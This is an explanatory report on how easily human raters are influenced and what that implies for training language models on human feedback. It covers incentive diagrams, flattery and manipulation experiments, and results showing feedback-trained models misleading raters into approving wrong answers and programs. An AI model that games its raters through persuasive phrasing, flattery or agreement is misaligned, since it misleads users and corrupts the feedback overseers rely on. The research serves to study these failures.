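# How easily human raters are influenced, and what that says about models of human feedback

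## Why does it matter how easily raters can be influenced?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, a program that writes text, to produce answers that people rate highly. Developers collect people's judgements of the model's answers, turn those judgements into a numerical reward, and adjust the model to increase that reward. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. It suits tasks where people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can define one, such as writing a tactful letter or explaining something clearly.

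A rater is anyone whose judgement of an answer is used as feedback, whether they are paid to judge or just use the product. Training rewards the answers that raters approve, and raters sometimes approve an answer for its confidence, length or friendliness when the content is wrong. If presentation alone can change their judgements, training on those judgements rewards presentation. The size of that effect depends on facts about people that can't be worked out from the training method.

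### From ratings to behaviour

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; November 2026 version), a textbook, divides the basic method into three steps. Developers train a language model that can follow a user's question, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, and then optimise the language model against the reward model.

The work behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models shows the steps in detail. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, began with GPT-3, which had only learned to continue text, and trained it further on example answers from a team of about 40 contractors. They then gave the contractors between four and nine answers to the same prompt and asked for a ranking. From rankings on some 33,000 prompts they fitted the reward model, a learned program that takes in a prompt and an answer and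 gives out a single number. If r(A) and r(B) are the numbers for two answers, the estimated probability that a rater prefers A is

> 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and each extra point for A multiplies the odds in its favour by about 2.7.

In the last step no person reads anything. The language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. What the algorithm increases is the score minus a penalty for drifting away from the earlier model:

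> score − β × log(probability of the answer now ÷ probability of the answer before)

A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started. The penalty limits how far the model can move in pursuit of high scores, but it applies equally whether an answer scores well because it is right or because it sounds right.

RLHF no longer dominates this later stage of training, as it once did. Lambert places it alongside fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct, supplies the reward. Such a check doesn't need a rater, so the problem of influence mainly affects answers that no program can check. Developers still pay people to judge those answers. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection among the tasks of the company's crowd workers.

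Paid raters and users are in different positions. Ouyang and colleagues screened their contractors, wrote them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Most of the prompts came from other people, and the contractors had to guess what those people wanted. The prompts also contained little or no information about the contractor who would rank the model's answers. A user who rates answers is the person the model is talking to, and the conversation may reveal their mood, their opinions and how much they know.

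Feedback from users also contains less information. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a reward model to predict "Love" reactions, hearts that users attached to roughly one message in a thousand. They built three versions of a language model that differed only in the weight on this prediction. In a live comparison, the version with the heaviest weight drew 28% more hearts than the version with none, but its tone had become more positive and bubbly and its helpfulness score had fallen. The researchers warn that optimizing too strongly for hearts produces repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which don't make the answers any better. The sign-offs presumably attracted hearts because users often leave one to end a conversation warmly.

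OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal. The model became noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with and flattered people at the expense of sound judgement. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It believes that user feedback contributed, but several things had changed at once, so the size of its effect can't be determined from this case.

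A model can become sycophantic before any rater is involved. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) follows sycophancy through the saved stages of fully open training runs and finds that it arises mainly before preference training, during pretraining and fine-tuning on examples. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a formal result by Shapira and colleagues that optimising against a learned reward can amplify biases in the preference data. These findings are compatible, since raters can reward and strengthen a habit the model already has. Sycophancy in a finished model is therefore poor evidence about what feedback training rewards. Finding out what it rewards requires a description of the reward itself, separate from the model's behaviour.

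### A graph with a rater in it

A causal influence diagram is one such description. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) formally defines it as a graph whose arrows never form a loop. Each node is a decision by the agent, a utility (the reward that training increases) or anything else that matters to the situation. Arrows run from cause to effect, so they show what the agent's decisions may affect. An arrow into a decision marks information the agent has when it decides.

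For a language model and a rater, the smallest useful graph is a chain:

> answer → rater's belief → rating → reward

The answer is the decision, and the belief is what the rater thinks after reading it, especially about whether it is correct. One could add arrows into the answer from the prompt and from whatever the conversation has revealed about the user.

Everitt and colleagues use a similar chain for a system that recommends posts and earns reward from clicks. Posts affect opinions and opinions affect clicks, so the system may gain by changing opinions. They call this an "instrumental control incentive", which more plainly means an incentive to influence. To test for it, they imagine keeping the agent's decision the same while one variable, such as users' opinions, takes the value it would have had under a different decision. If the expected reward changes, then influencing that variable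 is a means to reward.

In symbols, let U be the reward, let c be the information available to the agent, and let U[X(d)] be the reward when X alone responds to d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X in context c if, under every optimal policy (every way of deciding that achieves the highest expected reward), some alternative d gives

> E(U[X(d)] | c) ≠ E(U | c)

Applied to a rater, this means keeping the answer fixed while changing the rater's belief to what it would have been after a different answer. If the expected reward changes, there is an incentive to influence that belief. The incentive depends on context. A conversation with many signs that the user enjoys flattery may create an incentive that the next conversation lacks.

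The word "instrumental" limits these incentives to variables that the agent's decision can affect. An older definition counted anything that an agent would benefit from controlling, within its reach or not. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) points out that, under the older definition, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately.

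There is also a shortcut that needs no probabilities. Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph with a single decision D admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from D through X to a reward node U:

> D ⇢ X ⇢ U

The rater's belief lies on such a path, and so does the rating.

To say that a diagram "admits" an incentive means only that the incentive exists for at least one way of filling in the numbers behind the arrows. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) explains that a diagram can therefore show that an instrumental goal is absent, but not that one is present. Y cannot depend on X without a path between them, but even with a path, the conditional distribution P(Y | X) could be the same for every value of X. An arrow from answer to belief is therefore consistent with a rater who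 has never been influenced by how an answer is worded.

The graph therefore lacks the distributions on its arrows. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a graph, which fixes only the structure, from a model, which adds a conditional distribution for every node that is not a decision. For the rater, these distributions are P(belief | answer) and P(rating | belief). A rater model supplies them. It is an assumption about how a person turns an answer, along with what they know and feel, into feedback, and should not be confused with a reward model, which is a trained program. Anyone who predicts that feedback training will teach an AI model to mislead people has assumed some rater model, whether or not they have written it down.

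Even with the numbers filled in, an incentive describes the reward and only imperfectly predicts behaviour. Carey and colleagues assume an agent "smart enough" to do what serves its goals, but a given model may never find the trick that would increase its reward. The path criterion also cannot rank a huge incentive above a negligible one, which is the information a developer would most like to have.

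Using a reward model complicates this, because no rater reads the answers during optimisation and so no rater's belief changes. *Agent Incentives* proposes a similar remedy for the recommender, which is to reward it for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts. This removes the incentive to change opinions only if the model predicts what the original user would have clicked, without any effect of shifted opinions. A reward model trained on ratings from people whom persuasive answers had already won over does not meet that condition. Its scores partly reflect the raters' susceptibility, so the numbers on the arrows through the rater still matter indirectly.

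### The same graph with two kinds of rater

Suppose a model gets half of its answers right. For simplicity, assume that it chooses only whether to phrase an answer plainly or persuasively, and that whether the answer is correct depends on what it has already learned. Two groups of raters both approve 90% of correct answers in either phrasing, but they treat wrong answers differently.

| | Careful raters | Persuadable raters |
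|---|---|---|
| Approve a correct answer | 90% | 90% |
| Approve a wrong answer in plain phrasing | 20% | 20% |
| Approve a wrong answer in persuasive phrasing | 20% | 70% |
| Expected approval with plain phrasing | 55% | 55% |
| Expected approval with persuasive phrasing | 55% | 80% |

With careful raters, the expected approval is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20% = 55%, however the model phrases things. Swapping one phrasing's effect on belief for the other's doesn't change the expected reward, so there is no instrumental control incentive on belief. With persuadable raters, persuasive phrasing raises expected approval by 25 percentage points, to 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 70% = 80%, so there is an incentive even though the graph is the same for both groups.

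Persuasive phrasing also weakens the incentive to be accurate. If a is the share of answers that are correct and f is the share of wrong answers that raters approve, expected approval is 0.9a + (1 − a)f. Each extra point of accuracy therefore adds 0.9 − f points of approval, which is 0.7 with careful raters but only 0.2 once persuasive phrasing works. To gain 25 points of approval from careful raters, the model would have to raise its accuracy from 50% to about 86%. With persuadable raters, it can get the same gain by changing its tone.

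The gain from persuasion also shrinks as accuracy rises. In this example, persuasion adds (1 − a) × 50 points, where a is accuracy, so at 95% accuracy it adds only 2.5 points. An incentive to persuade that matters on hard questions may be negligible on easy ones.

The example was set up so that the decision did not include whether to give a right or a wrong answer. If it had, the careful raters would also have created an instrumental control incentive on belief, because a correct answer earns their approval by changing what they believe. The formal definition therefore covers informing a rater as well as misleading one, and it needs a companion notion to identify influence that doesn't come from giving a better answer.

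### Families of rater model

The rater models in use, or implied by common arguments, fall into a few families.

- Noisy but faithful: raters make random mistakes, but nothing except the quality of the answer shifts their approval.
- Limited information: raters judge soundly what they can see or check and miss the rest.
- Systematically biased: some feature other than quality, such as length or warmth, pushes ratings in a consistent direction.
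- Changeable state: the conversation, or something around it, alters what raters believe or feel, and their ratings follow.
- Mixture of types: some raters are easy to lead and others are not, and an average over them hides the difference.

Researchers usually assume that raters are noisy but faithful, often without deciding to. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that researchers commonly model preference data with the Bradley–Terry model, the formula given above for the InstructGPT reward model. This formula fits a score to a consistent taste for confident prose as readily as to a taste for truth, so the assumption of faithfulness enters only when somebody reads the score as quality. Agreement between raters doesn't establish faithfulness either, because raters who are misled in the same way will also agree. Ouyang and colleagues report that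 their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which gives some indication of how noisy the ratings were but not of whether they were faithful.

Systematic bias is easy to find in user feedback. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of training chatbots on live traffic, reports that people tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. They also skip the button after a clarifying question and press it after a final, concrete answer. Models that predict thumbs-up therefore favour long answers over useful questions. The developers judged these predictions unsuitable as a direct training target but kept them as an extra score for ranking candidate answers.

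*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) provides experimental evidence that raters have a changeable state. It reports that priming people's beliefs about what an agent can do had a statistically significant effect on which behaviour they preferred. The experimenters did the priming, so the result shows that preferences can be influenced this way but leaves open whether training would lead a model to do so.

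Each family of feedback models implies different incentives for the AI being trained. Noisy but faithful raters don't reward persuasion. Raters with limited information reward errors that are hard to spot, and biased raters reward the feature they favour in every conversation. A mixture of rater types matters most when the AI can tell them apart, because it can then flatter people who respond to flattery and speak plainly to those whom flattery would annoy.

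### What influenceability measures

Influenceability is how much features that don't improve an answer can raise a rater's feedback on it. In the worked example, it is zero for the careful raters and 50 points for the persuadable raters on wrong answers. It is a difference between two conditions, but several of the numbers researchers report are levels measured in a single condition.

To measure how easily raters can be influenced, we can compare their false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they judge to be correct, on plain and persuasive versions of equally wrong answers. We can also compare the rate before and after training that might have made answers more persuasive. A single rate isn't enough, because careless raters might approve 70% of wrong answers however they are phrased. Their false positive rate would be high, but persuasive phrasing wouldn't raise it.

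A reward gap is the average reward of answers with some feature minus the average reward of answers without it. It measures how easily raters are influenced only if the answers are otherwise equally good, which is hard to arrange for a feature like length. When the concern is about particular people, the relevant quantity is the share of users who are gameable, meaning that a model can get positive feedback from them by harmful or deceptive means.

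Other studies measure how an assistant's answers change people's beliefs, but don't test how those beliefs affect ratings. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 two-option reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with an assistant that argued for an assigned answer. The researchers recorded whether the assistant convinced each participant and how much the participant's confidence changed. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a consistently accurate assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently inaccurate one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers treated the two assistants as equally persuasive. Flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion, and people who scored high on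 need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys thinking, resisted persuasion best.

This evidence suggests that how easily people are influenced depends on their situation as well as on the person. Someone who gives an explanation a thumbs-up seldom finds out soon afterward whether it was true. Most users are therefore more like the participants who got no feedback, while a paid rater with a reference answer is more like those who got it.

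## How often do people accept a convincing wrong answer?

An experimenter can instruct a model to argue for a wrong answer without giving it any special training. The share of people it persuades gives a baseline for how easily people are influenced. But the developers of the commercial models in these experiments had already trained them on human feedback, so the baseline shows what an ordinary model can do and is only weak evidence about a model that has never learned from raters.

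Jones and colleagues ran four experiments of this kind on questions with known answers. They preregistered all four, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before analysing any data. The questions covered physics, probability, logic and general facts, and were hard enough that 90 students in a trial run got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. Participants first answered the questions alone, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, a model OpenAI has since withdrawn. Its instructions allowed it to make things up to defend its assigned answer.

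The first four conversations established the adviser's track record. Depending on the condition, the adviser defended the correct answer in all four, in two or in none. In the fifth conversation, which was the test, it always argued against the participant's own answer.

The first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, tested each participant on a question they had felt unsure about. Only participants in the first experiment saw the correct answer after each conversation. Without that feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 89% of participants, and one that had been right four times persuaded 90%. With feedback, the figures were 61% and 95%.

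People who are almost guessing change their minds easily, so these percentages need something to stand against. If c is a participant's confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the researchers assumed that the chance of switching without any persuasion was

> (1 − c) / 2

This came to about 40% on the unsure questions. The adviser defended the correct answer in about half of these tests, so the percentages cover both good and bad advice.

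### Giving up a correct answer

The third experiment, with 420 students, removed both complications. Each participant was tested on the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The adviser always argued for the wrong answer, whatever its record. By the same formula, only about 3% of participants would have switched by chance. Half the participants had no conversation and saw only a single line stating that the adviser's assigned answer was correct.

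| Share who gave up their correct answer | Adviser right four times before | Adviser wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Every number in the table is a rate of accepting a wrong answer, including the 67% for the "helpful" adviser. Feedback on correctness made people warier of an adviser that had been wrong, but people who had just watched an adviser be right four times abandoned a correct and confident answer two times out of three. The good record is arguably the more realistic case now, since a current model is right about most things that people can check and so already has a reputation for being right when it makes a mistake.

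Comparing the conversation with the hint comes close to measuring influenceability directly. The answer was equally wrong in both, but 42% of people accepted it after a conversation and 17% after a hint. Some of the difference may be due to labelling, because the instructions called the source of the hints "an experimental AI assistant" and the conversation partner simply "an advisor". On balance, conversation helped the adviser, even though the chance to question it should have helped participants catch its mistakes.

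People's opinions of an adviser didn't always match their behaviour. In the first experiment, participants who had seen the adviser fail four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them still took its advice on the next question. If ratings reflect doubts that behaviour doesn't, a developer who collects ratings might get a somewhat better signal than the switching rates suggest. But participants rated the adviser after five conversations, while feedback for training usually concerns a single answer.

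### Human advisers and the advantage of the truth

The fourth experiment used American adults recruited online, all of whom received feedback, and the adviser was now either GPT-5 or another participant. Across all conversations, participants ended up agreeing with the model 83% of the time and with the human 65%. They already agreed with the model more often in the first conversation, before either kind of adviser had a record. A good record then helped the model much more than it helped the humans. On the final question, participants accepted the model's answer 90% of the time if its record was perfect and 55% if it was mixed. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%.

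The human advisers were strangers defending an answer picked at random, often on a subject they knew little about. Even when they were defending the correct answer, they said something false in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. The result is a fair comparison of GPT-5 with an ordinary acquaintance, but not with an expert.

The evidence that true answers are easier to argue for than false ones is patchy. In the fourth experiment, human advisers won 65% of final conversations when they argued for the true answer and 33% when they argued for a false one. For GPT-5 the figures were 78% and 63%, a difference just short of statistical significance. Jones and colleagues also pooled the conversations in which the adviser's record could not affect the comparison, and found that models persuaded people of true answers 81% of the time and of false ones 71% of the time.

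Almost all of that advantage came from people who were sure of themselves. The estimated advantage was about 1 point for someone 50% confident in their own answer and about 17 points for someone 90% confident. Among people who started out correct, the predicted rate of persuasion was 82% at 50% confidence and 60% at 90% confidence. With one-line hints, the truth had no advantage even among confident people.

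People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right, since 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Another possible explanation for the true answer's advantage is that the model argues better for what it would have said anyway, since the true answer was normally the one it would have given if asked neutrally. The model also conceded in 8% of the conversations where it defended a false answer, but in only one of the 1,467 where it defended the true one. When the conversations with concessions were left out, the overall advantage fell just short of statistical significance, though the link with confidence remained.

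Raters are therefore least likely to resist a false argument on questions where they have no view of their own. Developers can get some resistance by hiring raters who know the subject, but users who ask a question because they don't know the answer have very little. The students had no financial reason to be right, though, and the questions offered only two options, so a careful professional with an open-ended task might do better.

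### When the adviser holds the evidence

People can check an argument against what they already know. Some earlier experiments removed that check by asking people questions about a text that only the adviser could read and quote from. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges reached the correct answer 74% of the time with a single human adviser and 80% with a single AI adviser. Accuracy rose to 84% when two humans argued for opposite answers. Dishonest humans often deceived the judges, but the AI advisers of the time were bad at lying. Judges chose correctly in 87% of sessions where the AI defended the wrong answer and in only 74% where it defended the right one.

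*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports that judges chose the wrong answer in 22% of sessions with a single AI adviser and 12% of debates. The researchers examined the causes of the 161 mistakes. In 74 of the single-adviser sessions, the judge couldn't get the key evidence from an adviser that was defending the wrong answer and quoting selectively. In only 14 did the judge go along with the adviser despite having no plausible evidence. Most of these judges, then, reasoned sensibly from a misleading selection of facts, which fits limited-information models of raters better than it fits a preference for confident prose.

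The 22% understates how often people accepted a falsehood, because it covers all sessions, including those in which the adviser defended the correct answer. The researchers chose at random which answer the adviser defended. If roughly half the sessions had a dishonest adviser and nearly all the mistakes happened in those sessions, people accepted the wrong answer in roughly four in ten of them.

A second adviser with the same access helps because it has a reason to quote what the first one left out. On controversial factual claims, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) again found that judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser, although human judges still reached only 70.1% accuracy. Ordinary feedback is closer to the single-adviser case, since a user normally sees one explanation and only the evidence the model included.

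### Chat against one-sided cards

Google DeepMind's study is much larger but contains no wrong answers. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky fund, or chose between two invented food supplements. They then heard a one-sided case and answered again.

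A third of them got that case from six static cards, which served as the control. The others chatted with the model for at least five exchanges. In one version the model had a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive. In the other, its instructions told it to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear or guilt. Among people who began on the opposite side, these shares crossed to the side being promoted:

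| | Cards | Chat with a hidden goal | Chat with instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The odds of crossing over after a chat with the instructed manipulator were 2.10 times the odds after reading the cards on policy, 3.44 times on finance and 1.42 times on health. A chat without instructions to manipulate also led to higher odds than the cards on policy and finance, but not on health, where the cards were reviews from a focus group and worked unusually well.

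Since the control group also read one-sided material, the odds ratios measure only what conversation adds to argument. Every group saw an argument, so nobody knows how many people would have changed sides without one. The gap between cards and chat in the finance result was 27 to 30 points, close to the 25-point gap between conversation and hints in the student experiment. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the cards contained reasons and the hints didn't.

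In the policy chats, instructing the model to use manipulative techniques made no statistically detectable difference to how often it changed people's minds, even though the share of its messages containing such techniques rose from 8.8% to 30.3%. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with slightly less persuasion.

For training on feedback, the more worrying numbers are participants' ratings of the chatbot, reported in an appendix. On policy, the chatbot averaged 4.25 out of 5 for helpfulness without instructions to manipulate and 4.24 with them. Ratings for balance dropped a little, from 3.70 to 3.50. On health, the manipulative version scored higher on helpfulness, 3.16 against 2.71. A reward built from such helpfulness ratings would create no incentive to avoid manipulation on policy questions and would mildly favour it on health.

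Results from one country may not carry over to another. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or America in 22 of 24 comparisons, sometimes changing their beliefs less while committing more readily to act.

### Switching, approving and preferring

These experiments mostly record whether people change their own answer. Training feedback instead records whether raters approve of a single answer or which of two answers they prefer. None of these three measures can be worked out from the other two.

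Suppose 100 people read the same wrong answer and an explanation for it. Forty already believed that answer, and the other 60 had the right one. After reading the explanation, 15 of the 60 switch to the wrong one, and nobody else changes their answer.

- The switching rate is 15 out of 60, or 25%.
- The false positive rate is 55%, because 55 people out of 100 now judge the wrong answer to be correct.
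- If a bare statement of the same answer would have won over five people, the explanation has raised approval by 10 points, and this is its contribution to influenceability.

If the same people also saw a well-explained correct answer and had to say which was better, the share choosing the wrong one could be far below 55%, since many of them would be seeing the objection for the first time. The share could also be higher, because someone who believes neither answer still has to pick one and might pick the friendlier.

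Switching rates depend heavily on who starts out correct and how sure they are. Approval rates also include people who shared the mistake from the start. When people choose between two answers, the result also depends on what the wrong answer is compared with. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed this effect in the reward model behind Claude 2, an early Anthropic assistant. The reward model scored persuasive replies that endorsed a user's misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction explained the mistake, the reward model scored the same wrong replies higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions and less often on the rest.

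For this reason, training on preferences may be safer than training on thumbs-up ratings, provided that at least one of the candidate answers is right and includes an explanation. When a model gives the same wrong answer every time, raters comparing its responses can only reward the more appealing version of that answer.

### Rating a reply that takes your side

The clearest recent evidence on ratings comes from replies about people's own conduct. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute that users of an online forum had judged to be their fault, then read a reply that either backed them or said they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds of live chat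 with a model set up either to back them or to tell them they were wrong.

Participants rated the agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat, the difference was about half a point on a seven-point scale. They trusted the agreeable model more and said they were more likely to use it again. It also changed their view of the dispute. After the live chat, people who had talked to the agreeable model rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where people rated themselves 43% to 62% more in the right and were 21% to 28% less willing to repair things.

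The reward gap here favored agreement even where outside opinion had gone against the user. The experiments don't show whether people were rewarding praise or punishing criticism, because the alternative to agreement was always disapproval. The researchers had considered a neutral reply, but found that people often read neutrality as support. For the conflicts discussed in the live chat, nobody had established who was at fault, so some of the agreeable replies may have been right.

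In one of the experiments, half the participants were told that a person had written the reply and half that an AI had. Those told it was an AI rated it lower for quality and trust, but its agreement swayed their judgement just as much, so a source's lower ratings aren't evidence that it has less influence.

Agreement has a weaker influence when people choose between two answers. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons that crowd workers had made for Anthropic, using a language model to label each pair on 23 features. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer the worker had chosen. But no single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than six percentage points, and workers also favoured truthful answers.

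That analysis could not separate agreeing with a user who is right from agreeing with one who is wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta have since done so in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). Across three collections of human preferences, they had a language model judge whether the user's claim was right and how far each answer went along with it. They then took the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

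| | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowd workers playing the user) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (real users voting) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of raters' preference for agreement is a preference for answers that agree with users who are right. Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' answers to their own questions, is the exception. When its users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, they strongly favoured the answer that agreed with them. Paid workers acting as users barely did, and the Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the answer that disagreed. We would expect this pattern if people mainly reward agreement with their own claims. But the three datasets also differ in their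 questions, models and instructions, so the rater's role is only one possible cause.

An older experiment by Sharma and colleagues points the same way. They gave crowd workers pairs of replies to 266 common misconceptions. One reply convincingly endorsed the mistake, and the other corrected it with an explanation. Five workers judged each pair, without the internet or any other way to check the facts. They usually preferred the correction, although less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The endorsing replies were strong because the researchers had picked each one as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, using a reward model. But the workers were judging somebody else's mistake, so they had no answer of their own to defend and no reason to feel flattered. This makes them a good stand-in for paid raters, but they may not represent users well.

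## Does training on human approval make wrong answers more convincing?

The advisers in those experiments defended wrong answers because researchers had told them to. Developers give no such instruction when they train a model on ratings, but the worry about RLHF is that the model might learn to argue well for wrong answers anyway, because raters approve of them. The two cases may look alike to raters. Jones and colleagues asked participants why an adviser had been wrong so often, and the participants gave similar ratings to the explanations that it was mistaken and that somebody had told it to argue for a wrong answer.

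Testing for this effect requires people to judge answers from the same model before and after training, without knowing which is which. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports what is still the main experiment of this kind with real raters. It calls the effect "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for unintended. The term applies when training makes a model better at convincing people that it is right without making it right more often, and nobody intended that result.

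### Correctness, judgement and the stand-in for judgement

The experiment keeps three rewards apart:

- C, true correctness, is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Finding it out takes careful people with no time limit, or thorough tests, so it usually costs too much to train on.
- H, human judgement, is 1 if a rater with limited time thinks the answer is right.
- P, the training reward, is an automatic stand-in for H, such as the score from a reward model.

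Training optimises only P. Wen and colleagues expected P to share H's weaknesses because it imitates H, so changes that raised P without raising C might also raise H. But raising P does not necessarily raise H. They mention an older summarising program that earned high automatic scores with barely readable text, which any reader would have rejected. To mislead people, a model has to learn something from P that also works on raters it has never encountered.

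Besides the false positive rate, they report an evaluation error rate, which is the share of all answers for which H ≠ C.

If training makes a model more persuasive without making it more accurate, approval should rise faster than correctness, and both of these rates should go up.

### Two tasks and three training runs

The first task used QuALITY, a collection of reading questions about long passages, which average about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), or very roughly 3,800 words. Wen and colleagues cut each question down to two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to pick an option and write an argument for it. The second task used APPS, a collection of programming problems. The model had to write a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, an average of 34 per problem.

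For the reading task, they started with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and first trained it to imitate answers and arguments from an earlier debate experiment. They then trained it in two separate runs, each with a different reward model. The task-specific reward model had learned from people's verdicts on answers and arguments in the single-adviser and debate experiments on the same collection of questions. The general one had learned from about 39,000 comparisons by visitors to Chatbot Arena.

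For programming, they had too few human verdicts to fit a reward model, so they watched how their raters worked. On average, a rater wrote 2.4 simple tests for each program. They therefore defined P as 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem, and trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B, another small open model, on P. This training run didn't use human judgements directly, but P imitated them well. Its correlation with a rater's verdict was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one rater and another, while the correlation for true correctness was only 0.49. Approval therefore depended more on whether a program passed a quick check than on whether it worked.

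### The raters and what they earned

Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for the reading task through the freelance marketplace Upwork and kept 35 after a trial of ten questions each. Most were teachers, writers, editors or college students, and all were native English speakers. For the programming task they hired 20 people, mainly computer science and electronic engineering students, and kept 10. They dropped readers with very low accuracy, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued. This screening probably removed some of the most easily influenced people, so an unscreened group might have done worse.

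Readers saw the question, both options, the model's answer and argument, and the whole passage. They had three minutes, which was enough to search the passage for a claim but not to read all 3,800 words, which would take an adult about a quarter of an hour at an ordinary pace. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the program and write their own tests. The researchers disabled copying so that nobody could paste the program into ChatGPT.

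Raters rated their confidence that the answer was right as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Only 75% and 100% counted as approval, so a rater who was unsure counted as rejecting the answer. No rater judged the same question twice or knew which version of the model had answered.

A reader earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one. In programming the payment depended on confidence as well: $9 for being right with full confidence, $4 for being right at 75%, $2 for being unsure or for being wrong at 75%, and $1 for being wrong with full confidence. Suppose a rater thinks a program has a 60% chance of being correct. Calling it correct with full confidence then pays on average

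> 0.6 × $9 + 0.4 × $1 = $5.80

The same verdict at 75% confidence pays $3.20, and "unsure" pays $2. This rewards overstating confidence, so Wen and colleagues warn against treating the confidence figures as probabilities. But the scheme doesn't favour approving over rejecting, and it applied equally to both versions of the model.

### More approval, about the same accuracy

In all three runs, approval went up and correctness barely moved.

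| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluation error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Raters whose error rate rose | 71% | 76% | 90% |

The false positive rates come closest to measuring how easily raters are influenced, because Wen and colleagues calculated them only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Each question had two options, so both versions must have picked the same wrong one. Raters therefore saw the same question, passage and mistake, and only the argument differed. The programming comparison is less controlled, since two programs can fail in different ways.

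Raters judged a modest sample of 250 questions for each task. The two versions were both right on 100 questions and both wrong on another 100, so each false positive rate is based on about 100 questions. If each answer received one verdict, the margin of error on a change would be about 13 points either way. The rise in programming could then be from about 5 to 32 points, and the rises in reading from about 10 to 37. The two reading runs also began from the same model, but its false positive rate was 41.0% in one comparison and 46.7% in the other, which gives some idea of how much these figures depend on the questions sampled.

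On the reading task, raters misjudged more than 40% of answers from the untrained model. After the model was trained on the task-specific reward, they misjudged 58.5%. That is worse than chance, although the comparison is slightly unfair because being unsure about a correct answer counted as a mistake. Raters must also have approved fewer correct answers than before, unless the questions used to calculate the false positive rate were untypical. About half of the answers were wrong, so a 24-point rise in the approval of wrong answers should by itself have raised overall approval by about 12 points, but overall approval rose by only 6.

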